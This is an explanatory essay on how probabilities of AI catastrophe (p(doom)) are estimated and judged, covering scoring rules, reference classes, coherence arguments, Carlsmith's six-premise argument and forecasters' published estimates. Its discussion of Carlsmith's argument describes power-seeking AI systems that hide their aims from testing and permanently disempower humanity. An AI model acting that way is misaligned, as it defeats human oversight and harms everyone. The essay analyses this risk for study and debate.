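Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scores can't reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They conclude that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million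 with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.

These numbers are correct for their example but make the problem look worse than it is. The two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary questions outweighs the small difference on the rare ones. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Counting how many of the rare events happen would require far fewer forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, at least one would happen about 95% of the time, so seeing none would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too high.

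Nobody can find 300 unrelated events that resemble extinction by AI. Tail risks are therefore hard to check mainly because they lack comparable cases, as in the alien example.

Forecasters also wait a long time to learn whether long-range forecasts were right. One alternative is to reward them for predicting each other's forecasts, which has worked as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that when evidence is scarce, the easiest way to predict other forecasters is to start from the last published median. Estimates could then converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

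### What Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving one-off events a probability. They accept forecasts of extinction from AI as academic work and think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They also think forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on the economy, can be useful in policy, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In the new preface, they add that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

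The follow-up essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) calls the warnings about extinction sincere but wrong. It agrees that governments invest far too little in preparing for pandemics, large cyberattacks and other catastrophes, but it opposes governments using a p(doom) to justify burdensome restrictions on AI when no validated method produced the number.

Their original essay gives several reasons why estimates may be too high, for instance that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates may be too low because, they argue, those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a sensible rule for legislators, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know what to believe, for whom an estimate that is too low is as much a mistake as one that is too high.

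### The reference class problem

Choosing the right comparison is difficult even when there is plenty of data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a philosophers' example about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Based on the whole crowd, there is a 99% chance that Alfred, one of the spectators, didn't pay. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and 9 of the 10 former Boy Scouts there paid, which makes the chance he didn't pay 10%. He is also Canadian, and 2 of the 3 Canadians paid, which makes it 33%. The best comparison would be with other Canadian former scouts, but Alfred is the only one.

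Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects all the main accounts of probability, from those that define it as a frequency to those that treat it as a degree of belief. An account can avoid the problem by allowing any coherent degree of belief, but then it no longer explains why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. Hájek proposes that every probability is conditional on some description of the case, such as "given that Alfred is a scout". This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one, but people still have to decide which description to use when they form a belief about Alfred.

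The same choice comes up with AI. It can be classed with new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, or with arrivals of a more intelligent species, which have often gone badly for less intelligent ones. The sceptical and worried groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues started from roughly these two comparisons. Advanced AI belongs to both classes and, like Alfred, is the only member of the class that combines them.

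Roth and Tolbert show that the problem becomes much less serious when people make many predictions. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital. Both fit all the existing data, but they disagree about thousands of patients. Those patients can serve as a new reference class. Their outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong, and statisticians can use the error to improve it. This method doesn't work for a single patient, or for the arrival of superintelligence, which humanity will face only once.

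### Political events looked unique too

Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Alexander's example is a team of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, giving a 17% chance that Joe Biden would be impeached. Nobody could rerun Biden's presidency to check, but Alexander argues that 17% would still have properties that 38% lacks:

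- Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time.
- Prediction markets and other good forecasters, working independently, arrive at something close to it.
- It moves in the right direction when relevant news arrives, and by an amount that most people find sensible.
- An oil trader who used it would do better in the long run than one who used a random number.

Forecasts of real political surprises have behaved this way. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January, and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. One success is weak evidence, but good forecasters have done well on large numbers of such questions.

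This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that only repeatable events have probabilities. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accept that one-off events can have probabilities and that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They disagree with Alexander about how different AI extinction is from the events that forecasters have shown they can predict. Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about politics. But he also gives a 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100, and says readers should treat that number exactly as they treat the others.

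Alexander's 20% lacks most of the properties that made 17% worth having. Nobody can check its calibration, and good forecasters don't converge on it. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, whereas the tournament's superforecasters gave about 2% for one that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. The later deadline may explain part of the gap, but the first event is also much worse, which should make it less likely. People revise their p(doom) in response to AI news, but nobody can tell whether they revise it by the right amount. Traders also can't profit from correctly predicting extinction.

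Some forecasting skill probably carries over to unprecedented events. Practised forecasters look for several reference classes and notice when their answers contradict each other, which should help with any question. But they learned how much weight to give each consideration by seeing how their forecasts turned out, and they can't do that for extinction. Their record on events that share causes with extinction, such as AI systems evading human control in small ways, should be a better, though imperfect, test of relevant skill than their record on elections.

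The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further and concludes from the disagreement that the predictions tell us little about the world. They vary so much "because we are clueless", she writes in a passage quoted by The Irish Times. With estimates this far apart, many must be far from whatever the evidence supports, but some may still be better than others. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that if people trust any of these numbers, it should be the superforecasters'. Anyone who ranks the forecasts this way already has a rough view of the probability.

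### Can anyone do without a number?

Defenders of p(doom) often argue that people who refuse to give a number still act on one. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. If that chance is 1%, the measure lowers it to 0.9% and prevents $1 billion of losses on average, which equals its cost. A government that weighs costs and benefits and rejects the measure is therefore acting as if the chance were below 1%, even if it never states a probability.

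The argument is sound, but it proves less than its defenders may want. The government's choice implies a probability below 1% only if the government decides by comparing average costs and benefits, and even then the probability could be 0.9% or one in a billion. Some choices imply nothing about the probability. For example, a government can adopt the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend without taking any view on extinction, because those policies would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

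But they also write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. This claim compares the danger of two unprecedented futures, and no reference class or validated model supports it either. If uncertainty rules out confident claims that AI will probably kill everyone, it should also rule out confident claims that slowing AI down would make things worse.

Replacing the number with words also makes a forecast vague. Alexander imagines an engineer reporting that a human landing on Mars by 2050 is "very unlikely". People would say the same about a landing on Pluto or in the Andromeda galaxy, though these are far less likely. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and "unlikely" covers both. Readers may mistake a percentage for a measurement, but in *We’re all going to die?* Hegemon accepts such numbers as long as everyone understands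 that they express subjective confidence.

### Why credences should obey the rules of probability

The least demanding standard for credences about AI catastrophe, explicit or not, is that they be consistent with one another. One reason to want this is Ramsey and de Finetti's Dutch book argument that someone with inconsistent credences can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

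The survey by Grace and colleagues produced inconsistent median answers of 5% for AI advances causing a disaster on the scale of extinction and 10% for loss of control over AI causing one. Someone who held both credences and treated them as fair prices would sell for 5 cents a ticket that pays $1 if AI advances cause the disaster, and buy for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if loss of control causes it. They would start 5 cents down and never get it back, because even if loss of control caused the disaster, they would owe $1 on the ticket they sold and collect $1 on the ticket they bought.

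According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, if a person's credences break the rules of probability, someone can construct a set of bets that those credences deem fair but that guarantees the person a loss. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny separately proved the converse in 1955. With suitable limits on the bets, no such set exists for a person whose credences obey the rules.

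An incoherent person can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, or might meet someone who offers the same bets in reverse, which would guarantee a gain. A winning bet on extinction is also worthless, because nobody is left to collect. Ramsey and de Finetti saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and on that view the lost money only makes the inconsistency visible. The person in the example puts a higher price on a bet on the narrower event, even though a bet on the broader event pays out whenever the narrower one does.

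The philosopher James Joyce published an argument in 1998 that doesn't involve betting. Joyce starts from the idea that credences should be as close to the truth as possible. Using the squared gaps of the Brier score, the person with 5% and 10% could move both credences to 7.5% and be certain to end up closer to the truth:

| What happens | Result of the bets | Total squared gap, 5% and 10% | Total squared gap, 7.5% and 7.5% |
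|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | −$0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0113 |
| AI causes it without a loss of control | −$1.05 | 0.9125 | 0.8613 |
| Loss of control over AI causes it | −$0.05 | 1.7125 | 1.7113 |

The improvement is small in two of the rows, but it occurs whatever happens. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, for any measure of accuracy that meets certain conditions. Philosophers still argue about those conditions. If accuracy is measured by the squared gap, no coherent set of credences has an alternative that is more accurate in every possible case.

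Neither the Dutch book argument nor the accuracy argument gives any reason to prefer 1% to 50%. A person who gives extinction a 1% chance and survival 99% is safe from a Dutch book, and so is a person who gives each 50%. Which credence is more accurate depends on what happens. A 1% credence in extinction has a squared error of 0.0001 if humanity survives and 0.98 if it doesn't, while a 50% credence has a squared error of 0.25 either way. Each person also expects their own number to be more accurate, so comparing expected accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement.

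### Evidence and reasons

A credence should also fit the evidence, which coherence alone cannot guarantee. titotal imagines a man, Ed, who knows almost nothing about volcanoes. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, roughly 700 times lower. Ed's credences may be coherent, but he has mistaken his ignorance for a reason to think the eruption fairly likely.

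Alexander's claim that a person with no knowledge at all should give AI destroying the world a 50% chance can lead to a similar mistake, because the number depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If the outcomes are extinction and survival, each gets 50%, but if survival is split further, for example into survival with and without control, each of the three outcomes gets a third. Alexander's main purpose, though, is to show that people do know something. Most technologies haven't come close to destroying the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability, but AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

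Evidence of this kind can rule out some numbers. Someone who gave AI extinction a one-in-a-trillion chance would have to be almost certain about technologies that nobody has built. But the evidence is too thin, and the choice of reference class too open, to single out one number. Some informed people defend 1% and others 10% after examining the same arguments, and nobody has shown that either group is misreading the evidence. So a p(doom) can meet this standard only loosely.

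Other people can judge how well a probability fits the evidence only if they can see the reasons behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their process and the evidence they considered. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing forecasters' reasons in detail, though they found those reasons weak, and they think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only combined numbers. Hubinger's ">10%" would not meet this standard on its own, because a reader can't see the steps that led to it and so can't tell which to dispute.

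The reasons behind a probability are also useful when the number is right. Harford retells a story about a large mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the planners had not considered whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, even if 10% were an accurate probability of AI catastrophe, nobody could tell from it alone whether to prepare for an AI that seizes control or for people who use AI to build weapons.

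Anyone with a p(doom) can meet this standard by publishing their argument for it, even if the argument is weak. Before governments impose burdensome restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor also want a justification that reasonable sceptics could not simply reject, and no current estimate has one. That includes estimates close to zero, because someone who says 0.01% also needs a reference class, a theory or a relevant track record to show why the risk isn't a hundred times higher.

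## How can an estimate be built from arguments and base rates?

People who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe usually choose a starting point and then adjust it. The starting point is often a base rate, meaning how often similar cases ended in disaster. Forecasters call an estimate an outside view if it comes from similar cases or other people's judgements, and an inside view if it comes from the details of the case. A few people have published the reasoning behind their estimates, so readers can see which choices produce the final number.

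### Why ignorance does not mean 50%

The principle of indifference is a weak basis for the 50% starting point that Scott Alexander suggests for someone who feels they know nothing about the question. The principle gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. It works for a die because the six faces are physically alike. The possible outcomes of advanced AI have no such symmetry, and the 50% depends on listing only two of them, extinction and survival.

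If we assign equal probabilities to extinction, permanent disempowerment, stagnation and flourishing, extinction gets 25%. "Doom" in the wider sense that includes disempowerment gets 50%, but only because two of the four outcomes are bad. Splitting flourishing into a future that people run and one that they share with AI systems lowers doom to 40%, without any new evidence about AI.

Dividing up time has an even larger effect. Applying the principle once, to whether AI ends humanity by 2100, gives 50%. Applying it to each of the seven decades from 2030 to 2100 gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving each one, so the probability of extinction is 1 − (1/2)⁷, or about 99%.

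An event can have only one probability in a coherent set of credences, so nobody can coherently accept all of these answers. Ignorance alone is no reason to prefer any of them. A person who starts at 50% has already chosen which possibilities to list separately, and needs a reason for that choice.

### Candidate base rates

Past cases seem to offer a firmer start. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for turning a count into a probability. If *s* out of *n* similar cases ended in disaster, the probability for the next case is

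(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0% and 100% when there are few cases. They come from assuming at the start that every underlying rate of disaster is equally likely, so the rule partly relies on the principle of indifference. This assumption matters less as the number of cases grows.

The table applies Laplace's rule to several classes that people have compared with advanced AI. The counts for technologies and prophecies are round numbers chosen for illustration.

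| Class of cases | Cases | Disasters | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relatives that modern humans met and that are now extinct (Neanderthals and Denisovans) | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| The same, plus chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans | 6 | 2 | 38% |
| Major new technologies | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Prophecies that the world is about to end | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |

The highest figure is 150 times the lowest. The figures in the species rows also depend on how disaster is defined. The great apes survive, but people decide what happens to their forests. If disaster means losing control, then all six cases count and the probability is 88%.

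Each class has a weakness that suggests whether its figure is too high or too low. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), calls the comparison with other species suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to build and train AI. Both points suggest that the species rates are too high. The rate for technologies is probably too low, because most inventions could not conceivably have ended civilization, and counting them adds safe cases that have little to do with AI.

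The failed prophecies are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody would be left to count one that came true, so any surviving civilization will find a perfect record of failure whatever the real danger was. The blogger Liam Robins, who once lowered an estimate because of this record but no longer does, adds that most of the prophets knew little about the threats they described. Robins would compare AI only with other cases in which leading experts warned that their own field might cause human extinction, and finds just one, nuclear weapons. With one case and no disasters, Laplace's rule gives 33%. Nearly all of that figure comes from the rule's starting assumption, which gives 50% when there are no cases.

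### Carlsmith's six premises

Base rates range from 0.5% to 75%, so an estimate has to depend mostly on arguments about AI itself. The best-known attempt to put numbers on such an argument is Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It covers one route to catastrophe, in which people lose control of power-seeking AI systems that permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith splits the route into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

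| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
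| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add another percentage point or two to the product to cover disasters in which AI seeks power but one of the premises is false.

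Premises 3 and 5 reduce the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Testing should also catch many bad systems before release, unless they hide their aims. On premise 5, he points out that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. Disasters of that size might frighten governments into acting, although he is pessimistic about countries cooperating.

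Carlsmith calls the 5% "highly-unstable". When he used low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022, a year after publishing the report, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. More confidence in premise 1 cannot fully explain the increase, because setting it to 100% raises the product only to 7.9%.

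A reader in December 2026 can update some of the inputs. AI systems have now solved famous open problems in mathematics, and companies compete to sell AI agents that plan and act, so the first two premises look much closer to certain than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% and changing nothing else gives 9.9%. But the probability of premise 3 should probably rise too. Carlsmith gave it only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to learn how to control such systems, and that reason is weaker if they arrive decades before 2070.

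### Does a long chain make the answer too low?

Critics of this method call it the multiple-stage fallacy. They argue that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. People are rarely comfortable giving a step more than 80% or 90%, and six steps at 80% multiply to 26%, however strong the case is. Small errors also compound, so someone who sets each of six probabilities a fifth too low ends up with about a quarter of the correct figure.

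A less obvious problem is that people find it hard to assume the earlier steps have happened when they judge the later ones. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Before anything happens, every step has a 60% chance, so a forecaster who multiplies the six 60% chances together gets 4.7%. The right answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 26.6%.

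The careless forecaster forgot that each step towards disaster is also evidence that control is hard. If the first step happens, the probability that control is hard rises from 50% to 75%, which raises the chance of the next step from 60% to 75%. The chances of the six steps are therefore 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and these do multiply to 26.6%. Carlsmith's method is difficult to use properly because a person has to imagine having already been surprised several times and work out what they would then believe about AI.

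Carlsmith discusses both problems in the report. He replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, so using fewer steps may introduce the opposite error. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also accepts the criticism that catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, so he treats his product as a lower bound. But he says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false.

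The objection identifies a bias in the method, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. The bias lowers the estimate for whichever outcome requires every step to happen. If someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each 80%, survival gets 26% and catastrophe 74%. A useful check is to build separate arguments for survival and catastrophe from scratch. If the two estimates add up to much less than 100%, the person has set the probabilities of the individual steps too low.

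A survey gives a rough idea of the size of the bias. Froolow (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, asked 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk for their probabilities on six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that someone would invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks, and set no deadline. The average answers to the six steps multiplied to 18.7%, while the same people's direct estimates of the probability of the catastrophe averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The multiplied figure was therefore about a fifth lower than the direct one for the whole group, and about a quarter lower for the 14. Part of that gap may come from routes to disaster that the six steps leave out, or from the way Froolow averaged the answers.

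### Froolow's simulation

Froolow, who has a background in health economics, collected these answers to show that multiplying six averages ignores how far apart the individual answers are. Froolow borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to study why humanity has seen no aliens. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for step 1, another's for step 2 and so on, multiplies the six, and repeats this 5,000 times.

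Slightly more than half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The results bunch at the low end because a high answer can't cancel a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise that. Froolow concludes that the risk from out-of-control AI is probably low, with a small chance that it is very high.

Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% summarizes the 5,000 results by the geometric mean of their odds, an average that very small values pull down strongly. The ordinary mean of the same results is about 9.6%.

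If the results represent worlds that we might live in, the ordinary mean is the right one to use. Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 1% or 19%. Their probability of catastrophe is then 10%, by the ordinary rules of probability, while the geometric mean of the odds would give 4.6%. Froolow's own results show the problem. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute 2.5 percentage points, which is already more than 1.6%. Froolow accepts that the ordinary mean has a plausible defence and regards the spread of the results as more important than either average. (Whether geometric means are a good way to combine experts' opinions is a separate question.)

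The simulation also treats the steps as unrelated, since it mixes answers from different people. Suppose half the respondents had given 90% to every step and the other half 30%. Multiplying each person's own answers and then averaging gives 26.6%, but drawing each step from a random person gives 4.7% on average, the same mistake as in the example of the two possibilities. Someone who expects AI to be hard to align may also expect it to be hard to stop, and mixing the answers breaks that connection. When a reader raised this, Froolow multiplied each respondent's own answers instead:

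| How the answers were combined | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Steps drawn from different people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's own six answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The same 42 people's answers therefore produce estimates from 1.6% to 17.3%, depending on two choices about arithmetic. A few extreme answers also have a large effect. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the headline estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

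The simulation covers only some kinds of AI catastrophe. One of the six steps was that nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. The average respondent put the probability of this at 62.5%, which leaves a 37.5% chance that somebody does. Froolow counts those cases as avoiding an *out-of-control* catastrophe, so in some of the "low-risk" worlds people use AI to cause a disaster on purpose.

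Froolow's finding about the spread holds up better than the headline figure, and it gives funders a reason to pay for research into whether the risk is tiny or enormous.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Simulations like Froolow's vary the numbers but keep the structure of the argument fixed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken. Suppose a scientific report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's reasoning is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

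P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the total comes to just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Flaws of this kind are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The share of flawed papers is higher than the share retracted, since many stay in print. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, expected a yield of at most 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

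A safety case for a particle collider in New York had a subtler flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. This weakens the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, just as it weakens the record of failed prophecies. The experts who approved the collider had not noticed the problem, although Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the danger was still extremely small.

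The formula has a large effect on reassuring arguments about AI. Suppose someone has an argument that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, is 80% confident in the argument, and thinks the risk would be 10% if it failed. The total is

0.1% × 0.8 + 10% × 0.2 = 2.08%

or about twenty times the original figure. Only 0.08 percentage points come from the argument, and the other 2 come from the chance that it is wrong. Being 95% confident in the argument would still leave a total of about 0.6%.

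The hardest part is choosing the 10%. It is the probability the person would give without the argument, so choosing it brings back the problem of the starting point. Replacing it with the 0.5% base rate from failed prophecies gives a total of 0.18%, while the 75% from extinct human relatives gives 15%. Ord and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They thought most people would agree that nobody knew how likely a disaster was if the safety report was flawed, and concluded that the report should not be the final word on the collider's safety.

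Doubt about an argument moves an estimate towards whatever the person would believe without the argument, so it lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones. Someone whose argument makes catastrophe 99% likely, and who is 80% confident in the argument and would otherwise say 10%, should say about 81%. Doubt barely changes an estimate that is already close to what the person would otherwise believe, so it matters most for people with figures close to 0% or 100%.

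The correction should be applied only once, to the output of an argument. A superforecaster who says 0.4% may have already allowed for being wrong, so correcting the figure again could count the same doubt twice. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses reduces the correction needed. If two independent arguments both gave 0.1%, and each had a 20% chance of failing, both would fail only 4% of the time, and the corrected estimate would drop from 2.08% to about 0.5%. But arguments that share an assumption, such as that AI will stay under human control, would tend to fail together.

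### How much the adjustments matter

In June 2025, Liam Robins estimated the probability of doom by combining an argument with an outside view. Robins assigned a probability to each of a list of claims that would undermine the case for doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that alignment is solvable. This produced an inside-view estimate, which Robins then reduced to allow for outside evidence. Robins repeated the exercise in 2026.

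| | Inside view | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 essay | 30.63% | 2.76% |
| 2025 figures as given in the 2026 essay | 37.5% | 3.38% |
| 2026 essay | 42.22% | 17.42% |

The two versions of the 2025 figures differ, but in both the final estimate rose at least fivefold in about a year, while the inside view rose by less than half. Robins attributes most of the increase to a change of method.

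In 2025, Robins started with an inside-view estimate of 37.5% and multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave much lower figures, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. Together these factors cut the estimate by 91%, to 3.4%. Robins called them Bayes factors (likelihood ratios), but those should multiply odds, and Robins applied them to probabilities. Applying them to the odds gives 5.1%. Under Robins's method, even someone who began certain of doom would have ended at 9%. The factors also overlap, since superforecasters already know that earlier predictions failed and that companies continue to build AI.

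By 2026, Robins had dropped the factors for failed prophecies and for the calm of insiders. Many insiders were no longer calm, and Robins had come to think that people could see a serious danger and go ahead anyway. Robins kept the superforecasters but took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 40% on the inside view:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

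If Robins had kept the 2025 method, the new inside view would have produced 3.8%. A year of news about AI therefore accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of the rise from 3.38%, and the new way of adjusting accounts for the other 13.6.

The new method is no easier to defend in detail. Robins describes the 60% weight as largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% on the superforecasters would have given 9.1%, and averaging the log odds instead of the probabilities, at the same 60% weight, would have given about 4.9%. The two numbers in the average may also describe different events. The superforecasters' figure is for an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, whereas Robins accepts that "doom" can include a permanent dictatorship that leaves people alive.

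## Should deep uncertainty be stated as one number, a range or something else?

A reader who sees only Liam Robins's final estimate of 17% can't tell that a slightly different adjustment would have given 5% or 9%. Some philosophers and risk analysts conclude that a single probability is the wrong way to express a belief based on so little evidence. Others would keep the number and state how firm it is.

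### Weight and resilience

Suppose 100 of a factory's last 1,000 machines broke down within a year, so an engineer gives the next one a 10% chance of breaking down. A colleague also gives a newly invented machine a 10% chance, but only on a hunch, which he trusts about as much as a record of one breakdown in ten machines. After each sees one more machine break down, the engineer's estimate rises to 101 in 1,001, or about 10.1%, while the colleague's rises to 2 in 11, or about 18%.

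The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, he wrote, but it always adds weight. Keynes later warned that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable", and *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) traces this remark to his idea of weight. People easily confuse uncertainty with improbability when they discuss AI. Thin evidence for a catastrophe does not make it unlikely, because the evidence against it may be just as thin.

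A credence is resilient if more evidence would change it little. Credences with a lot of evidential weight are usually resilient, as the engineer's was, but a credence can be resilient without that weight. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the example of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Almost nobody has evidence about this, yet 50% is clearly right, and hardly anything a person could learn would change it.

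A stable p(doom) isn't necessarily based on much evidence. Most participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament kept roughly the same estimates through months of argument, perhaps because they were stubborn, or because nobody had evidence strong enough to change their minds.

### One number and a statement of its resilience

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that people should give their exact best guess and then say how far it might move. In one of his examples, someone puts the chance of famine in South Sudan this year at 12% and expects that another five hours of work would move the estimate by 6 percentage points. Another example gives 12%, with a 95% range of 0% to 45% for what the median superforecaster would say.

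Someone could do the same for AI by saying, "10%, but I think a year of good research would probably take me down to 4%, with a one-in-six chance of taking me up to 40%." A coherent person's credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences they expect they might have later, and here five-sixths of 4% plus one-sixth of 40% is 10%. Someone who says 10% but expects the evidence to push them higher on average should already be giving a higher number.

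Lewis opposes rounding an uncertain estimate to "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely", because rounding discards information. In the forecasting research he cites, sorting forecasts into seven levels made everyone's Brier scores worse. Superforecasters lost accuracy when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10 percentage points, but not when they rounded to the nearest 5. That evidence comes from ordinary short-range questions, but rounding extinction forecasts to the nearest 10 points would also discard information, since it would turn both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% into zero.

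A statement of how resilient an estimate is has to specify what counts as new evidence. A commenter under Lewis's essay pointed out that this could be what a person expects to learn, what they could work out by thinking hard, or what a superforecaster would say in their place. An estimate can be much more resilient to one of these than to another. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate shifted with his mood, so even an afternoon's reflection could change it without any new evidence.

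People can use a credence's resilience to judge whether research is worth funding. If they have to act immediately, though, standard decision theory uses only the credence, so a 10% credence based on long records leads to the same choice as a 10% credence based on a hunch. Defenders of single numbers and defenders of ranges mainly disagree about whether that is reasonable.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws one marble, and each of these bets pays the same prize:

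| The bet wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with the known chance. No single set of probabilities justifies both choices. Preferring red to blue implies that red is more likely than blue, but preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies the opposite, because yellow wins in both of those bets.

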